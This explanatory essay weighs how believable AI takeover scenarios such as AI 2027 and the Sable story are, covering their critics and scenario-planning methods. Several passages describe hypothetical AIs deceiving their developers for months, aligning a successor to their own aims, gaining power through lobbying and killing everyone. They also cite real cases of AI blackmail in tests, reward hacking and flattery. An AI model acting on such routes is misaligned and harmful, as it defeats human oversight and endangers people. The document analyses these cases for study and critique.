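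The authors wrote the Race ending first because they found it most plausible. They added the other ending partly to show how the same starting point might lead to success, and partly because a single ending would have made them look more certain than they were. Lifland told Filan that they had tried for some time to write a happier ending that did not depend on solving the safety problem within a few months. They could not find political assumptions that made a longer slowdown believable, so the happier ending they published relies on people having more luck than they deserve. They recommend neither ending, and saved their recommendation for *AI 2040*.

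### Why the story is set in the authors' modal year

According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median date for superhuman AI had been 2027 since late 2022, but he moved it to 2028 two months before *AI 2027* came out. He was persuaded mainly by an argument that Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic had been developing in the project's timelines research. Lifland's median was 2031. The team kept the title because 2027 was still about the most likely year and, Alexander admitted, because changing it would have been annoying.

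A median can move in this way while the mode stays the same. The table shows two made-up forecasts by the same person of the percentage chance that superhuman AI arrives in each year.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | Later or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First forecast | 8 | 18 | 25 | 14 | 35 |
| Revised forecast | 4 | 12 | 20 | 15 | 49 |

In both rows, 2027 is the most likely single year, since the last column covers many decades. But the chance of superhuman AI by the end of 2027 has fallen from 51% to 36%, so the median has moved from 2027 to 2028.

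Lifland told Filan that he expects such a long tail because companies are increasing their computing power and research staff at rates they can't sustain into the 2030s. If those increases are enough to produce superhuman AI, it will probably arrive fairly soon. Otherwise, progress will slow and it could arrive much later.

The choice of year affects how fast the story should move. Lifland thinks that if automating programming takes little computing power and research, the remaining steps to superintelligence probably will too. Early automation therefore tends to go with a rapid rise to superintelligence, and a story set at his own median date should probably have moved more slowly throughout. Alexander suggested reading the published version as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning one faster than about four-fifths of the futures the team considered possible. This description is honest,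 but the title does not convey it. Several newspapers later compared the old modal year with the team's newer medians, which exaggerated how much the team had changed its mind.

### What the authors expect to gain

Kokotajlo and his team think that people who discuss AI abstractly can overlook contradictions that become obvious when somebody tries to write down the events. For example, when they asked what Agent-4 would do after escaping from its developer, they couldn't find a good answer, although many people assume that an AI with hostile aims would try to escape, as Sable does. The leading companies own most of the advanced chips, so a runaway AI would soon fall behind the systems still inside those companies, and somebody might notice it and raise the alarm. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 stays with its developer, where it can design its own successor and advise the people in charge.

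This also makes a vague disagreement specific. A reader who prefers the Sable version can argue about how many chips a fugitive AI could get, or whether Agent-4 could make its successor share its aims. Lifland granted that an AI that could not do this might have little to lose by escaping.

As another example, *AI Futures Project*, a page on the funding website Manifund, says that people who work on AI policy often underestimate the effects of AI that companies use internally before releasing it. These effects are harder to overlook when writing a dated story, because the author has to decide who has access to which model each month.

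To encourage disagreement, the AI Futures Project offered $100 to anyone who found an error, at least $250 for changing the authors' minds about an important forecast, and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario. It also offered to bet against critics. Critics found mistakes in the timelines model, and the team corrected them. But Lifland told Filan he was disappointed that so little good work had built on the story, given how many people read it. He also said readers had focused on the year more than he expected.

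The last benefit is that readers can check a detailed scenario against events. "AI will transform the economy" could hardly turn out false. Kokotajlo and colleagues instead predicted that AI agents in mid-2025 would score 65% on a particular test of basic computer tasks, and people have since graded many claims like this. But nearly all the claims that readers can check in time to be useful come from the early chapters. Success there shows that the authors understand AI progress and the companies behind it, but is much weaker evidence that they understand what a superintelligence would do.

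Before publication, the AI Futures Project conceded that any forecast as specific as AI 2027 "will inevitably be inaccurate", and the foreword calls much of the story guesswork. Its writers consider it plausible that the progress they fit into 2027 could happen up to five times faster or slower, taking about ten weeks or five years. In the story's most shocking event, an AI that has taken control kills everyone. Many of the writers thought such an AI was about as likely as not to do this, and Lifland now puts the chance below 50%.

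Their comparison with predicting a third world war is another concession, but also a defence. Officers who play out an invasion of Taiwan do not expect a real war to follow the same course. If they discover that one side runs out of missiles in the second week, the exercise has been worthwhile even if no invasion happens. A scenario could also be useful even if its events never occur. However, Kokotajlo and colleagues also gave predictive accuracy as their goal, so they can't answer every criticism of the story's accuracy by pointing to its usefulness.

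### When the characters become superhuman

The most serious objection is that the method depends on imagining what somebody would do next. The authors can do this for a president or a chief executive, and reviewers who know how governments work can correct their mistakes. From September 2027 onwards, the most important question is what Agent-4 would do, and nobody has any experience of such a mind. Criticism also becomes less useful in these chapters, where the authors need it most. If Agent-4's plan looks foolish to a reviewer, the author may have made a mistake, or the reviewer may have missed why the plan is clever.

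Kokotajlo and colleagues raise this problem themselves. Just before the committee's vote, they write that they are now guessing the strategy of systems more capable than the best humans, and compare this to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. They could have written only that such an intelligence would find some way to win, but they think this would have lost much of the project's value, because having to be concrete gave them a better sense of the strategic situation. That is a good reason to write the later chapters, but it doesn't make them more likely to be accurate.

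The stronger case for the realism of AI 2027 rests on how it portrays the AI. Its superintelligence, Agent-5, gains influence through ordinary office politics and lobbying, helped by good advice and by officials' fear of losing to China. AI 2027 deliberately does not claim that a superintelligence could talk anybody into anything, and it says the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as persuasive as a typical corporate lobbyist. It treats Agent-5's abilities as a minimum, since if an AI could take control with skills we already understand, one with greater skills presumably could too, perhaps in a way we can't imagine.

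This works fairly well for persuasion, but some other steps in the Race ending need much more than a lobbyist's skill. Agent-4 has to make its successor share its aims, which is the problem its human makers failed to solve. Filan asked why an AI should succeed almost at the first attempt. Lifland replied that it would put perhaps a thousand times more intellectual work into the problem than people had, and that passing on its existing aims might be easier than instilling new ones, though he was not certain of either point. AI 2027 also attributes much of Agent-4's advantage to numbers and speed, with 300,000 copies that think roughly fifty times faster than a person. This is close to what Vinge called weak superhumanity, the kind that a human author can portray most easily.

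The timing of the plot also limits how much errors in the later details matter. Lifland puts the point of no return near the end of 2027, more than two years before anybody dies. By then people have decided to keep racing, to go on using an AI they had reason to distrust, and to give it authority. An author can judge those decisions from ordinary knowledge of how frightened and competitive people behave. The treaty, the robots and the biological weapons come later, and even if they are all wrong, people in the story may still have lost control in much the way it describes. However, Agent-4 and its successor have been deceiving their makers for months by the point of no return, and their methods had to be invented.

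Lifland told Filan that the particular safety techniques in the story matter mainly as an "existence proof", an example of how something of the kind could happen. The whole Race ending could serve the same purpose for someone who sees no believable route from today's companies to an AI takeover. But it proves that such a route exists only if every step would work, and nobody has yet been able to test the steps that only a superhuman AI could carry out.

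## The view that detailed takeover stories deserve little belief

Since nobody can test the late chapters of *AI 2027* or the Sable story, some critics conclude that such stories deserve hardly any belief. Their reasons concern evidence, arithmetic and the history of technology, and each needs a separate answer.

### Claims that no observation could refute

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), three founders of the AI company Mechanize, complain that Yudkowsky and Soares's book offers parables where it needs evidence. They found that the chapter giving the main reason to expect AI to develop unintended aims contains a dialogue of about 800 words between two aliens, over 1,400 words about an imaginary company training an AI called Mink, and almost no research on real systems.

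Barnett and colleagues ask that a prediction about superintelligence follow from a theory that has evidence behind it and also makes checkable predictions about earlier systems. They call a prediction without such a theory "functionally unfalsifiable", meaning that in practice no observation would count against it. They do not ask to see a hostile superintelligence, which they say would be unreasonable. They compare the book's suspicion of friendly AI to suspecting that a colleague's home-made cookies are poisoned, which they say nobody should believe without specific evidence. They add that millions of people use AI every day and rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone.

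*Mechanize Work’s essay on unfalsifiable doom*, a point-by-point reply by S.K., answers that an AI may not attempt a takeover unless it knows it could succeed. If so, both sides should expect weak systems to behave well. That good behavior would then be evidence for neither side, and Yudkowsky and Soares would need another basis for their confidence.

Researchers can get some evidence about takeover stories by testing their premises. Two engineers might disagree about whether a bridge would survive a load far heavier than any it has carried. Past crossings are consistent with both opinions, but the engineers can still test samples of the steel and measure the cables. The Sable story assumes that training can give an AI aims its developers did not intend, that these aims survive further training, and that the AI hides them when hiding helps. Researchers can look for all of this in existing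 systems.

In the rest of their essay, Barnett and colleagues test premises of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training an AI to evolution, which gave people many desires that nobody could have predicted. Barnett and colleagues reply that evolution can only adjust genes, while training directly adjusts every connection in the network, so its results should be more predictable. They also dispute that developers get only one try. Microsoft is too powerful for anyone to switch off easily but could not conquer the world, and they expect AI to spend a long time at similar intermediate levels of power, where people can notice and correct problems. If these arguments are right, they count against the book, so its case can be refuted.

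Premises have to be precise before anyone can test them, though, and the criticism is stronger on this point. In an online appendix, Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of misbehaviour by real AI systems, including blackmail in tests, cheating at programming tasks and extreme flattery of users. They think this is what one would expect if AI had "alien drives", but Barnett and colleagues find the same behaviour distinctly human. Neither side had said beforehand which kinds of misbehaviour would count as alien, so the list cannot settle the disagreement. Whether the drives are alien may not matter for how dangerous AI would be. A commenter on Barnett and colleagues' essay on the Effective Altruism Forum thought that a single human who became superintelligent would also be very dangerous, simply because of selfish preferences.

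Another commenter correctly pointed out that some failures might appear only in very capable systems, and that a sound argument is evidence too. A claim that is hard to check can still be true. But Yudkowsky and Soares are nearly certain of their conclusion, and the lack of checks is a good reason to be less certain than they are.

### A thriller is not a sample of the future

Gary Marcus, who read a little of *AI 2027* in draft, praises it as fiction in *The “AI 2027” Scenario* but objects that it persuades through narrative technique where it should rely on forecasting. As an example, he quotes a passage in which a troubled president wonders whether the AI systems are really on America's side. He also notes that the story often turns to politics when readers might ask how the next AI works. For instance, readers learn about Agent-3 partly through a briefing in which someone shows it to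 the president.

Yudkowsky gave a related warning in a 2007 essay on what he called generalising from fictional evidence. When he tried to discuss AI, people kept bringing up *The Matrix* or the *Terminator* films, as though these were past cases to learn from. But nobody observed those events, and a writer chose each one because it suited the story. Even a very careful novelist has to pick one outcome at each point, where an analyst would spread probability over several. The warning applies to the Sable story as much as to Hollywood films, and its authors would probably agree.

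Kokotajlo and colleagues also defend their story by arguing that research supports it. Marcus partly accepts this. He calls the supplement on AI programmers thoughtful, and thinks it makes a decent case that AI could program better than any person by 2027. However, the supplement shows only that this could happen, and just one of its three forecasts put the chance by then at 50% or more. The rest of the story also requires AI systems to acquire drives of their own and decide to get rid of us.

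Marcus mainly complains that the story gives no mechanism. Each AI from Agent-1 to Agent-5 is more impressive than the last, but the explanations of how anyone builds them get less detailed. Agent-2, for example, improves by training on huge amounts of data that other copies of it produce. Marcus grants that this works in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. Nobody knows how to do it for a question such as what a 30% tariff would do to the world economy.

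Anyone in the Stone Age who could explain exactly how to make a wheel would already have invented it, and the same is true of Kokotajlo and colleagues and Agent-4. An honest forecast of a breakthrough must therefore be vague about how the breakthrough works and rely on trends instead. This excuses the missing mechanism, but it also means the forecast can be no more reliable than the trends.

Marcus also thinks the story should have included a probability for each step. He supposes, generously in his view, that it needs eight independent events with a 5% chance each. The chance of all eight is then 0.05⁸, or about four in a hundred billion, and he concludes that he is far more likely to die from an asteroid. But the steps are not independent. Once AI has automated programming, for example, automated AI research is much more likely. If the first event has a 5% chance and each later one has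 a 50% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all eight is about 0.04%. That is ten million times larger than Marcus's figure, though still small, as it would be for any story with so many parts.

Marcus's appeal to experience was more persuasive. He recalls that in 2012 people heard everyone would have driverless cars by 2017, but in 2025 such cars were running in about ten of the world's 20,000 cities. He expected AI research agents likewise to remain demonstrations, "still being debugged", for years. He soon turned out to be wrong on this point, as METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic shows.

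### A curve that reaches infinity

The most detailed criticism of the dates in *AI 2027* is *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), by a computational physicist who writes under the pseudonym titotal. It criticizes the model of when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to program as well as a leading company's best engineer but much faster and more cheaply.

The simpler version of this model extended METR's trend in task length, measured here at 80% reliability. It started from 15 minutes in 2025, with a doubling time of 4.5 months that shrank by 10% at each step in the accelerating case. The forecasters described this in words, and titotal worked out the equation. If H₀ is the starting length, T₀ is the first doubling time and α is the fraction by which each doubling time shrinks, the length after time t is

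H(t) = H₀ × (1 − αt/T₀)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − α))

When α is 0.1, the exponent is about −6.6. As t approaches T₀/α, the part in brackets falls to zero and the task length goes to infinity. With a doubling time of 4.5 months, this happens after 45 months. The table compares the curve with steady doubling every 4.5 months. It counts 2,000 working hours as a year and leaves out a further speed-up, included in both cases in the model, because AI would help with the research.

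| Months from start | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% quicker |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 12 | 1.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 24 | 10 hours | 38 hours |
| 36 | 64 hours | 5 years |
| 42 | 160 hours | 6,800 years |
| 45 | 256 hours | infinite |

The curves are close together for the first year, when data could help to choose between them, and very far apart by the third. The accelerating curve also makes other disagreements matter much less. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would have to manage ten-year tasks, while his fellow forecaster Nikola Jurkovic thought six-week tasks would be enough. AI reaches these two lengths more than two years apart with steady doubling, but less than eight months apart on the accelerating curve.

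Surprisingly, H₀ does not affect when the curve reaches infinity. On this curve, an AI that could manage only 15 nanoseconds of work would take about 44 months to reach 15 minutes, and could then do tasks of any length within another month. A Reddit user ran the full model, which also includes slower cases, with a starting value of 15 nanoseconds. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, though the median was 2035.

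In AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the forecasters reply that how quickly AI improves depends on how capable it already is, so anyone who lowers the starting length should also lengthen the first doubling time. By that rule, the 15-nanosecond AI would start with a doubling time of about sixteen years, and the curve would not reach infinity for more than 160 years.

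This is a good answer to the nanosecond test, but it doesn't determine α, and the data barely constrain it. METR's trend had eleven data points at the time. A curve of the same accelerating form fitted them well and reached infinity by 2030. Another curve, made up by titotal for comparison, fitted about as well and gave a task length of only a few months in 2030. Depending on which of six such curves one chose, one could predict a superhuman coder within a year, within ten years or never. AI Futures Project agreed with this part of the critique and said it would have fit on their own blog.

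They also admitted several mistakes. The model assumed that AI was making research 1.1 times as fast in 2025 and would make it 8.5 times as fast by the time of the superhuman coder. Running the model backwards to 2022 gave a figure of about 0.6, which would mean that AI had been slowing research down. This happened because of a programming error. Halfway between 2025 and the superhuman coder, the code used a speed-up of about 3.1 instead of the 1.9 Lifland had intended, and correcting this moved the median date nine months later. The graph of AI progress that the team had published and shared did not come from the model, and it also contained an error.

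Corrections from titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few of the team's own, moved the median in this version of the model from August 2027 to November 2029. They also lowered the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. A reader who trusted the original graphs would have been too confident. But 30% is still a serious possibility, and AI Futures Project now thinks it should have given the accelerating case more weight.

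The two sides also disagree about what such models are for. titotal wrote that a physicist wants a model to have either strong theoretical support or a good match with existing data before anybody bases decisions on it. AI Futures Project replied that people have to decide anyway. Someone who starts law school is betting that lawyers will still have work in ten years, whether or not they put a number on it. *The practical value of flawed models*, a response on LessWrong, adds that anyone who is extremely uncertain about AI should assign a real probability to it transforming the world within our lifetimes. Both replies are reasonable arguments for preparing for early dates, but they don't support believing in a particular date.

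The criticism also concerns only the timing. If the superhuman coder arrived in 2035, the rest of the plot could unfold in much the same way.

### What new technologies normally do

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take the outside view and ask how earlier technologies changed the world. They reject treating AI as a separate and possibly superintelligent species, and see it as a tool that people can and should keep under control. They compare it to electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal but took decades to do it. The journalist Derek Thompson summarises some of what they consider normal. New technologies often create financial bubbles and monopolies, and they can go through a dangerous early period before regulation catches up, as American meatpacking and coal mining did.

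On this view, the slow part comes after an invention, when companies have to find uses for it, reorganise their work and learn when to trust it. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that it makes sense to base forecasts on the idea of a superhuman AI built in a laboratory. They think an AI's abilities depend on its surroundings as well as its design, so it would have to learn from long experience of the real world, which would limit how fast it could improve. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next fifty years.

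AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that AI will start improving itself within two to ten years and become capable enough to make such limits irrelevant. If that is right, electricity is the wrong comparison, because it could not do research to improve itself. The speed of adoption also matters less in the early stages of a takeover. In the Race ending of *AI 2027*, Agent-4 needs only one company and a few frightened officials to rely on it, not the whole economy. Slow adoption would be a greater obstacle later, when the AI systems need robots and factories.

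At a two-day workshop in July 2025, several members of the two groups looked for firm disagreements about the next few years and, to their surprise, found none. That November they published the result in Asterisk as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini first drafted. Much of it concerns "strong AGI", meaning AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best people, and can do virtually everything they do, but faster and more cheaply.

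Both groups agreed that AI would be a normal technology until strong AGI arrived. They thought it possible that AI would beat human experts on nearly all existing tests by 2027 or 2028 and still sometimes fail to book a flight to Paris in 2029. Neither group expected strong AGI before 2029, though the *AI 2027* team only just agreed, with medians of 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2033 for Larsen and 2035 for Lifland. The team's forecasts have since moved earlier.

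Asterisk's joint statement also contains a concession from each side. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland accepted that high test scores can greatly exaggerate how useful an AI is in practice. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that if somebody develops and deploys strong AGI within ten years, their view will have failed or stopped being useful. The outside view therefore describes what will happen if AI continues to resemble earlier technologies. The two sides disagree about whether it will, so the outside view does not show that strong AGI is far away.

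Because both groups expected much the same events for several years, a record of good short-term predictions could not show which of them was right about the ending. Barnett and colleagues' complaint about untestable endings therefore applies to the reassuring view as well.

### What writers about AI catastrophe leave out

A story can also seem more realistic than it is because its author leaves out the obstacles. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) looked for such omissions in academic papers on existential risk from AI, the risk that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. In September 2024 they searched the journal databases Scopus and Web of Science and found 233 records. After removing 45 duplicates and reading the remaining abstracts, they kept 110 papers. At least two of the three reviewers then read each paper in full, using a shared list of points to look for.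 They excluded another 29 papers, which left 81.

Bareis and colleagues asked how the papers defined AI and risk, how they handled time and probability, and what material and social conditions they considered. Many papers treated AI as a rival to humans and used its wins in games or tests as evidence of general ability. A considerable number linked the loss of control to consciousness, sentience or autonomy, often without explaining how a machine would acquire them. Numerical estimates were very common. One paper argued that AI would permanently disempower humanity by 2100 at the latest. Bareis and colleagues think such figures make guesses look precise and their authors look like experts.

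Most strikingly, almost none of the papers discussed the material and social conditions that AI depends on, such as chips, money, data centres, companies and politics. They assumed that its abilities would keep growing. One of the few exceptions was a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, who argued that physical limits and falling research productivity would slow this growth.

Bareis and colleagues conclude that these futures are closer to "wishful worries" than to plausible paths that policymakers should prioritize. Their evidence supports a weaker conclusion. A paper that ignores the supply of chips has not shown that a takeover is plausible, but the omission is not evidence that a chip shortage would prevent one. The review also describes its findings as applying to "many" or "almost no" papers, without exact counts, so readers cannot tell how common each fault is.

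The review also misses much of the debate, as Bareis and colleagues partly acknowledge. They considered only journal articles in two databases, but a great deal of the writing on this subject is in books and on blogs. *AI 2027*, published after their search, describes data centres, power supplies, espionage and the rivalry between America and China in detail. It does much better than the papers in the review, at least on material conditions.

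### What the sceptics would accept

Barnett and colleagues think the most plausible future risks are those with direct precedents that people can already study, such as flattery and reward hacking, in which an AI scores well without doing what its developers wanted. They would take a scenario more seriously if it began with one of these faults, explained why repeated corrections failed to remove it, and predicted what people should see along the way.

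Marcus wants several scenarios with a probability for each, an account of how each new AI works, and some allowance for the field's long history of delays. Bareis and colleagues would accept speculation that starts from real constraints, such as financial bubbles, ownership of the data centres and conflicts over chips. But they would be suspicious of the probabilities Marcus wants, so a writer could not fully satisfy both.

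For titotal, a story is fine as long as nobody presents it as rigorous research. When the AI Futures Project offered prizes for alternative scenarios, titotal wrote one called *Slopworld* and said it was not a forecast. In titotal's view, a forecast needs a model that matches past data or has a strong theoretical basis, but titotal declined to propose one because any attempt would probably also be shaky.

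Narayanan and Kapoor accept that something like strong AGI could emerge gradually from long use in the real world, but they think that outcome is too distant to foresee or plan for. According to a commenter on *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a forum post, Narayanan said he would significantly change his assessment if a fairly general personal assistant worked without special preparation in 2025 or 2026. Both have also written that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI succeeds in repeatedly improving itself.

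## The view that scenarios should be judged for plausibility, not probability

Marcus wanted a probability for each step of *AI 2027*, but many professional scenario writers would refuse to give one. Since the 1950s, military and business planners have written sets of different stories about the future to test whether their plans would work in all of them. They want every story to be plausible, but most think that asking for its probability defeats its purpose.

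### Stories for testing plans

The practice began at RAND, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force. *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?* (Millett, 2009) describes how the strategist Herman Kahn wrote out different chains of events that could lead to nuclear war with the Soviet Union. The stories, which Kahn always presented as hypothetical, persuaded the Air Force that a crisis could end in many ways, some much better than others. An officer who has read four such stories can look for a plan that works in all four without knowing which is most likely.

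Two corporate planners, Ian Wilson of General Electric and Pierre Wack of Royal Dutch Shell, later asked Kahn whether businesses could use the method. Wilson's team wrote four futures for the American consumer market up to 1980, and Wack's wrote two for international oil up to 2000. They also changed the meaning of "scenario". Kahn's scenarios were chains of events, but Wilson's and Wack's mainly described how the world might end up, however it got there. A reader can judge such a description by whether its parts fit together. *AI 2027* is closer to Kahn's kind, so a reader also has to judge every step.

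Shell made the method famous. In one group of its scenarios, oil-producing states restricted supply, and in another, growth continued without a crisis. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) recounts that when producers imposed an embargo in 1973, Shell's leaders had already worked through a scenario of that kind.

Wack disliked probabilities because he thought managers used statistical forecasts to avoid thinking, and would treat a story with a number attached as one more forecast. Wilson's team had put rough probabilities on its scenarios for General Electric, but Wilson gave this up after joining the consulting group at SRI International and working closely with Shell. Peter Schwartz learned the method at both SRI and Shell and wrote *The Art of the Long View*, the book that most later planners relied on.

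### Why planners leave out the numbers

Suppose a shipping company assigns a 60% probability to a calm year, 30% to expensive fuel and 10% to a closed canal. Its managers will probably plan for the calm year, although the closed canal is the one that could bankrupt the company. Planners who follow Wack would tell them to treat all three as equally likely and prepare for each.

Millett reports several other reasons for leaving out numbers. A figure such as 30% suggests an accuracy that nobody has and distracts readers from the reasoning in the story. Forecasts that extrapolate from past trends tend to miss the sudden breaks that scenarios are meant to explore. Teams can usually agree that a story is plausible but rarely agree on how probable it is, so arguing about numbers can ruin the exercise.

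Assigning probabilities to scenarios also has a logical problem. The probabilities add up to 100% only if the scenarios cover everything that could happen, and nobody has a complete list of what could happen over the next thirty years. A list that had to cover a superhuman AI's options would be even less complete.

Millett, who has worked on more than a hundred scenario projects, nevertheless favours probabilities in many cases. In his experience, people say they treat all scenarios equally but drift towards the ones they find most interesting, which tend to reflect the company's culture and wishes. Having to give numbers makes them look at likely futures they would prefer to ignore. It also makes them explain their judgements, so that colleagues can find hidden assumptions.

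Some of Kahn's colleagues at RAND had developed a method along these lines, called cross-impact analysis. In the version Millett used at the Battelle research institute, experts choose up to 24 factors, list two to four possible outcomes for each, and give every outcome a starting probability. They then estimate how much each outcome would raise or lower the chance of the others. A computer program uses these estimates to push each outcome's probability up to 1 or down to 0, and groups the resulting scenarios by how often they come up. The final frequencies are no more reliable than the experts' guesses, but critics can see and dispute each guess.

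The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, faced the same choice when it wrote *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, a set of AI scenarios. It considered giving each scenario a likelihood but decided against it, because it wanted policymakers to take every one seriously. To build the scenarios, CFG started from nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI agents could make AI research at least three times as fast. Of the 512 possible combinations of answers, it discarded those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and sorted the rest into about ten groups.

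CFG admits that people differ about what is plausible. For example, it discarded futures in which America and China race each other in AI before AI can speed up its own development, on the grounds that governments would not yet see AI as a national security priority. Another reader might object that America and the Soviet Union raced to the Moon without any prospect of the technology speeding up its own development. CFG also left out futures in which anyone can download very powerful models and no large-scale misuse follows. It did not consider these futures unlikely, but thought that misuse mattered more to policymakers. That is a sensible way to choose what to prepare for, but, as with the AI Impacts vignettes, the number of scenarios in which something happens does not indicate how likely it is.

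### Wilson's criteria

Wilson published criteria for good scenarios in 1998, and Abdelwahed and colleagues use five of them:

- A scenario is plausible if it can happen. It does not have to be likely.
- It is internally consistent if the lines of reasoning it combines do not contradict one another.
- It is relevant if it offers specific insights that bear on the decision at hand.
- It is challenging if it contests what the organisation conventionally expects.
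- A set of scenarios is differentiated if its members differ in structure and are not variations on one base case.

Only plausibility and consistency concern realism. Relevance depends on the reader, and requiring every scenario to challenge expectations can make the set less realistic. If everyone expects a calm decade, such a set will leave one out, even if it is by far the most likely outcome.

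"It can happen" is also a loose standard. *Plausibility indications in future scenarios* (2013) requires enough evidence to consider a scenario "occurrable", and that evidence has to come from outside the story. Its proposal was tested on scenarios for Phoenix, Arizona. Abdelwahed and colleagues focus instead on whether the events make sense together, and define this precisely enough for a computer to check.

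### A formal test of plausibility

Polyscene is a program that generates scenarios. The analyst describes the starting situation, the actors and their goals, and the conditions each action requires. The program then searches for chains of events, up to a fixed length, that meet Wilson's criteria. For a chain to be plausible, every action must be possible in the situation where it occurs, and the chain must meet four further conditions.

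1. Every action by an actor serves that actor. It brings the actor closer to its goals, replies to something done to the actor, or starts a chain of actions that leads to one of these.
2. After the first action by an actor, every such action depends on an earlier event, replies to one, or undoes one.
3. Every event that nobody chose, such as an accident, leads to a later action by some actor.
4. No actor acts from a situation that the story has already passed through, since everything in between would then have led nowhere.

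One event depends on another if the earlier one changed something that the later one requires, and nothing in between changed it again.

Abdelwahed and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified version of Shell's exercise, set in 1972. Oil producers have formed a cartel, and an importing country supports an ally with a hostile neighbour. In the disruption story, war breaks out, the importer resupplies its ally, and the cartel imposes an embargo on the importer. The importer wants its ally resupplied and its own economy strong, while the cartel wants the embargo. The table shows how far each has achieved its goals.

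| Situation | Importer's score | Cartel's score |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 | 0 |
| After war breaks out | 1 | 0 |
| After the importer resupplies its ally | 2 | 0 |
| After the cartel imposes the embargo | 1 | 1 |

The resupply raises the importer's score and the embargo raises the cartel's, so both actions serve the actors who take them. The events are also connected, because the importer can resupply its ally only if there is a war, and the cartel responds only because of the resupply. Nobody in the model chose the war, but it leads to the resupply. The story would fail if it stopped at the outbreak of war, or if the importer took its supplies back and then sent them again, which would be a loop.

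The other criteria exclude further stories. A story in which the cartel splits up while its embargo remains in force contradicts itself, because the embargo needs a united cartel. A story that ends with the resupply is irrelevant to Shell, whose concern here is whether the importer can still afford oil. Among stories with at most three events, only two meet all the criteria. They are the disruption story and one in which the cartel splits and the importer's economy grows.

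The example also shows two weaknesses in the test. First, it doesn't require actors to look ahead. The importer finishes with the score it started with, because its help to its ally provoked the embargo. An importer that saw this coming might not have sent the supplies. Ignoring foresight matters little in a rough model of governments, but it matters much more for a superhuman AI, which would presumably look further ahead than the author. Second, the analyst has to know what every actor wants. Abdelwahed and colleagues point out that if the analyst had forgotten to give the cartel a reason to want an embargo, the program would have rejected the disruption story as implausible. People disagree about what goals an AI that nobody has built yet would have.

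Abdelwahed and colleagues also tried the program on real conflicts. They described relations among China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States on 1 January 2021, and allowed stories of up to five events. Across the eight scenarios the program produced, five of the fifteen pairs of countries went to war. Three of those pairs did fight by January 2026: Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Iran and the United States. None of the other ten pairs did.

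Someone choosing five pairs at random would have included all three wars only about 2% of the time. But Iran was already hostile to Israel and the United States at the start, and the researchers wrote the model after the wars happened. Some pairs also stayed at peace only because the stories were short. When the researchers allowed seven events, the program found eleven outcomes instead of eight.

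Its results for shipping include a scenario that was only partly right. A drought at the Panama Canal led the shipping company Maersk to move some cargo across Panama by rail in 2024. In the scenario, ships also avoided the canal, but the cause was a blockage, and they sailed around South America because the model contained no railway. The program also missed the factories in Europe that stopped work in January 2024 when attacks in the Red Sea delayed their parts. In the model, a factory stops only after a disruption, three late deliveries and two draws on its stock, which is too many events for a five-event story.

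### Tools from forecasting

Polyscene can check a story only against a model that somebody has already written down. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) offers tools for the messier arguments that contain most claims about AI. It treats a scenario as a conditional prediction. One of its examples is that if someone builds a human-level AI that is cheap to run and easy to copy, many people will lose their jobs. Such a claim can be wrong even if it has no date. The paper also counts a plan as a conditional prediction, because its author claims it will work if carried out. *AI 2040* is a plan in this sense.

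The first tool Armstrong and colleagues use is to extract a claim that events could prove false. The philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that AI is impossible because a machine could never recognise the truth of a certain kind of statement about itself. His argument is hard to test because it sets no limit on what a machine could do. But the intuition behind it suggests a weaker, testable claim that self-reference will cause trouble for advanced AI. Armstrong and colleagues warn against exaggerating an opponent's claim or watering down one's own when extracting a claim to test.

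They then look for hidden assumptions. Lucas's argument assumes that a real computer program would behave like an ideal reasoner that instantly knows everything that follows from its beliefs. No person is like that, and a program might not be either. Once the assumption is stated, people can argue about it directly instead of having to decide which expert they admire more.

Their most original tool, which they call a counterfactual resiliency check, is to imagine that history had gone slightly differently. The economist Robin Hanson predicted another great technological revolution from the dates of earlier ones, including the beginnings of farming and industry. But a different climate could have delayed farming, and a Europe without large coal reserves might have industrialised much later. If those dates were partly accidents, it is unclear why the next revolution should follow the same pattern.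 Moore's law, the long-running exponential improvement in computer chips, does better. It is hard to think of a small change to history that would have broken it, as long as technological civilisation survived and perhaps there was a free market.

Armstrong and colleagues present this check as a new method that still needs work. They observe that their tools usually leave people more uncertain, because an argument doesn't apply to futures in which its assumptions fail. Limiting the claim to futures in which they hold makes it weaker but more likely to be true.

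### Eight checks for an AI scenario

Someone reading a story about AI takeover can combine these ideas into eight checks.

1. Capability: the actor can take the step in the situation described, without contradicting anything earlier. This joins Wilson's criterion of consistency to the basic requirement that Abdelwahed and colleagues place on every action.
2. Motive: the step serves the goals of whoever takes it. This also comes from Abdelwahed and colleagues.
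3. Connection: the step depends on what came before, accidents have consequences, and the plot does not go round in a circle. Abdelwahed and colleagues are again the source.
4. Testable claims: the story implies something that people could find to be false. This is a tool of Armstrong and colleagues.
5. Hidden assumptions: the reader can state what has to be true for the story to work. This too comes from Armstrong and colleagues.
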